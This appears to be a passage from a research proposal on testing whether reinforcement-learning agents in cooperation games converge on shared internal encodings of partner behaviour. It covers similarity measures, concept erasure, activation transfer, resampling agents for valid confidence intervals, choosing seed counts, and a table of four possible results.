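Before comparing the 60 agents, researchers should check that their measures can detect the difference they care about. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, propose that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network does, and only to those. The *ReSi* benchmark (2024) tests such measures on groups of models designed so that the right answer is known.

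To check a measure of whether one agent's record can be translated into another's, researchers could train small networks to store the partner's last two moves in the same three ways as the toy agents A, B and C. The measure should detect the count of cooperations in the networks modelled on A and C, but not fully in those modelled on B. Its score should also fall when researchers delete the record of the partner from a copy of a trained agent, and stay about the same when they add activity unrelated to the partner.

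### Removing the shared direction

If a direction for contributions transfers from one agent to another, researchers can test whether both agents use it by removing the direction from the first and its translation from the second, then letting both play. If they do, each agent should have trouble telling forgiving partners from tit-for-tat partners. Removing the direction for welfare should instead make each agent mistime its defections against partners that retaliate when their score is low.

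*LEACE* (2023) describes a way to remove all linear information about a variable while changing the state as little as possible. An older method often had to delete dozens of dimensions and damaged unrelated information. *LEACE* also compares its results with random erasure, which barely changed the performance of most of the language models tested. In a transformer, later layers may recompute the record from the moves, so researchers have to remove it from each layer in order. In a recurrent network, they have to remove it again every round.

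Removing one variable can damage another. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if an agent's directions for contributions and welfare have a cosine of *ρ*, removing one leaves √(1 − *ρ*²) of the other's length. At *ρ* = 0.6, removing welfare would shorten the direction for contributions by 20%. A different linear map can remove one and preserve the other exactly, but it amplifies some activity by a factor of 1/√(1 − *ρ*²), which is 1.25 at *ρ* = 0.6 and 3.2 at *ρ* = 0.95. When the two directions nearly coincide, any linear edit that removes one must either shorten the other or greatly amplify some activity.

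It is also unclear what it means for a partner's record to be absent, since a partner's share of cooperations always has some value. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, used erasure only for symptoms, which a patient may not have, and considered it ill-defined for variables such as gender. Researchers could therefore change the record as well as delete it, by moving the state to the position typical of a more or less generous partner.

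Transferring activity between agents would provide even stronger evidence. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) does this between networks in both directions and judges their similarity by the resulting behaviour. In the experiment proposed here, the second agent should treat a mean partner as generous after receiving the part of the first agent's state that encodes a generous partner. The number of maps Grant's method needs grows linearly with the number of networks, so 60 agents would not require a separate map for each of the 1,770 pairs.

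### Why 45 pairs are not 45 observations

Ten agents form 45 pairs, but each agent belongs to nine of them. If one agent has an unusual encoding, all nine of its scores will be low. In one of Wolski and colleagues' implementations, three of the eight seeds were noticeably weaker than the rest. Those three agents would affect 18 of the 28 possible pairs.

To see how much this matters, suppose the similarity of agents *i* and *j* is *μ* + *gᵢ* + *gⱼ* + *eᵢⱼ*, where *g* belongs to an agent and *e* to the pair. With *M* agents, the average over all pairs has variance

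4σ_g²/*M* + σ_e²/[*M*(*M* − 1)/2].

The formula comes from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which compared 38 models in 703 pairs. Its first term shrinks only as the number of agents grows. If σ_g² and σ_e² are equal, two-thirds of the variance between pairs comes from the agents. The 45 pairs then carry as much information as about 7 independent pairs, and a standard error that treats them as independent is 2.5 times too small. The example is realistic, since the study attributed 61% to 85% of the variation in its outcomes to individual models.

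The remedy is to resample agents:

1. Draw ten agents at random from a recipe's ten, allowing repeats.
2. Form all the pairs, leaving out any that match an agent with itself. On average, 4.5 of the 45 will be of this sort, and their perfect scores would inflate the result.
3. Recalculate the whole statistic, including any corrections.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

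For comparisons between recipes, researchers draw agents separately within each recipe. The language-model study's intervals excluded zero in 3% of 300 simulations with no real association, within the intended 5%. Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, recommend the same approach for comparing people's brain activity, and warn that resampling pairs directly produces more false positives. Economists have a similar problem with trade between countries. *Inference with Dyadic Data* (2015) studies a formula for standard errors that allows for correlation between any two pairs that share a member.

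A simpler option is to use each agent in only one pair, as Forkel and colleagues propose. Ten agents then give five independent scores. This wastes information but is a useful check.

None of these methods can show how a fourth architecture would behave.

### Are ten seeds enough?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson and colleagues, 2017) reports a "significant" difference (p = 0.0016) between learning curves that each averaged five runs and differed only in their random seeds. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) warns that common practice in the field produces weak statistical evidence. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of runs from the size of the effect one hopes to detect.

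*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate *s*, the standard deviation of the difference between two conditions. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of Δ at the 5% level, the usual approximation is

*n* = (2.8 *s*/Δ)².

Ten seeds can therefore detect a difference of about 0.9 *s*, and detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 32 seeds. Ten seeds per recipe should be enough to find a large gap in decodability between the main and control environments, but finding a subtle difference between recipes would need more.

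Using the same seeds in both environments may make the comparison more precise. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared an economic simulation with and without a basic income. With 22 shared seeds, the 95% interval for the effect on wealth inequality ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent widened it to between −0.097 and 0.018, which includes zero. Pairing helps only if runs that share a seed are positively correlated, and that correlation may be much weaker here because the two environments reward different behaviour.

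### Four possible results

Contribution history and partner welfare could give different results, so each needs to be judged separately. In the table, agents "converge" if their similarity exceeds that of untrained and control agents by more than the variation from resampling.

| Result | What researchers would find | What it would imply for naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| No encoding | Agents play well, but probes do no better than on untrained and control agents. | Evidence against this variable. Agents that play well must store something about their partners, so another summary may be the natural one. |
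| Encoding without convergence | Each agent's own probe works on new partners, but strict transfer fails and the layouts of states are no more alike than in the baselines. | The information may still be natural, because many learners carry it. Its format is not, so a probe made for one agent can't be trusted on another. |
| Convergence within one recipe only | Agents that share a recipe converge, but agents from different recipes do not. | Weak support. The agreement probably comes from the architecture or learning method, and the 300 and 600 pairs that share only one of these can show which. |
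| Convergence across recipes | Agents converge across architectures, learning methods and both main environments, and removing the shared direction changes play in both agents of a pair. | The strongest support this design can give, though only for a strategic variable, among learners that faced the same kinds of partner. A moral concept such as fairness would need further tests. |
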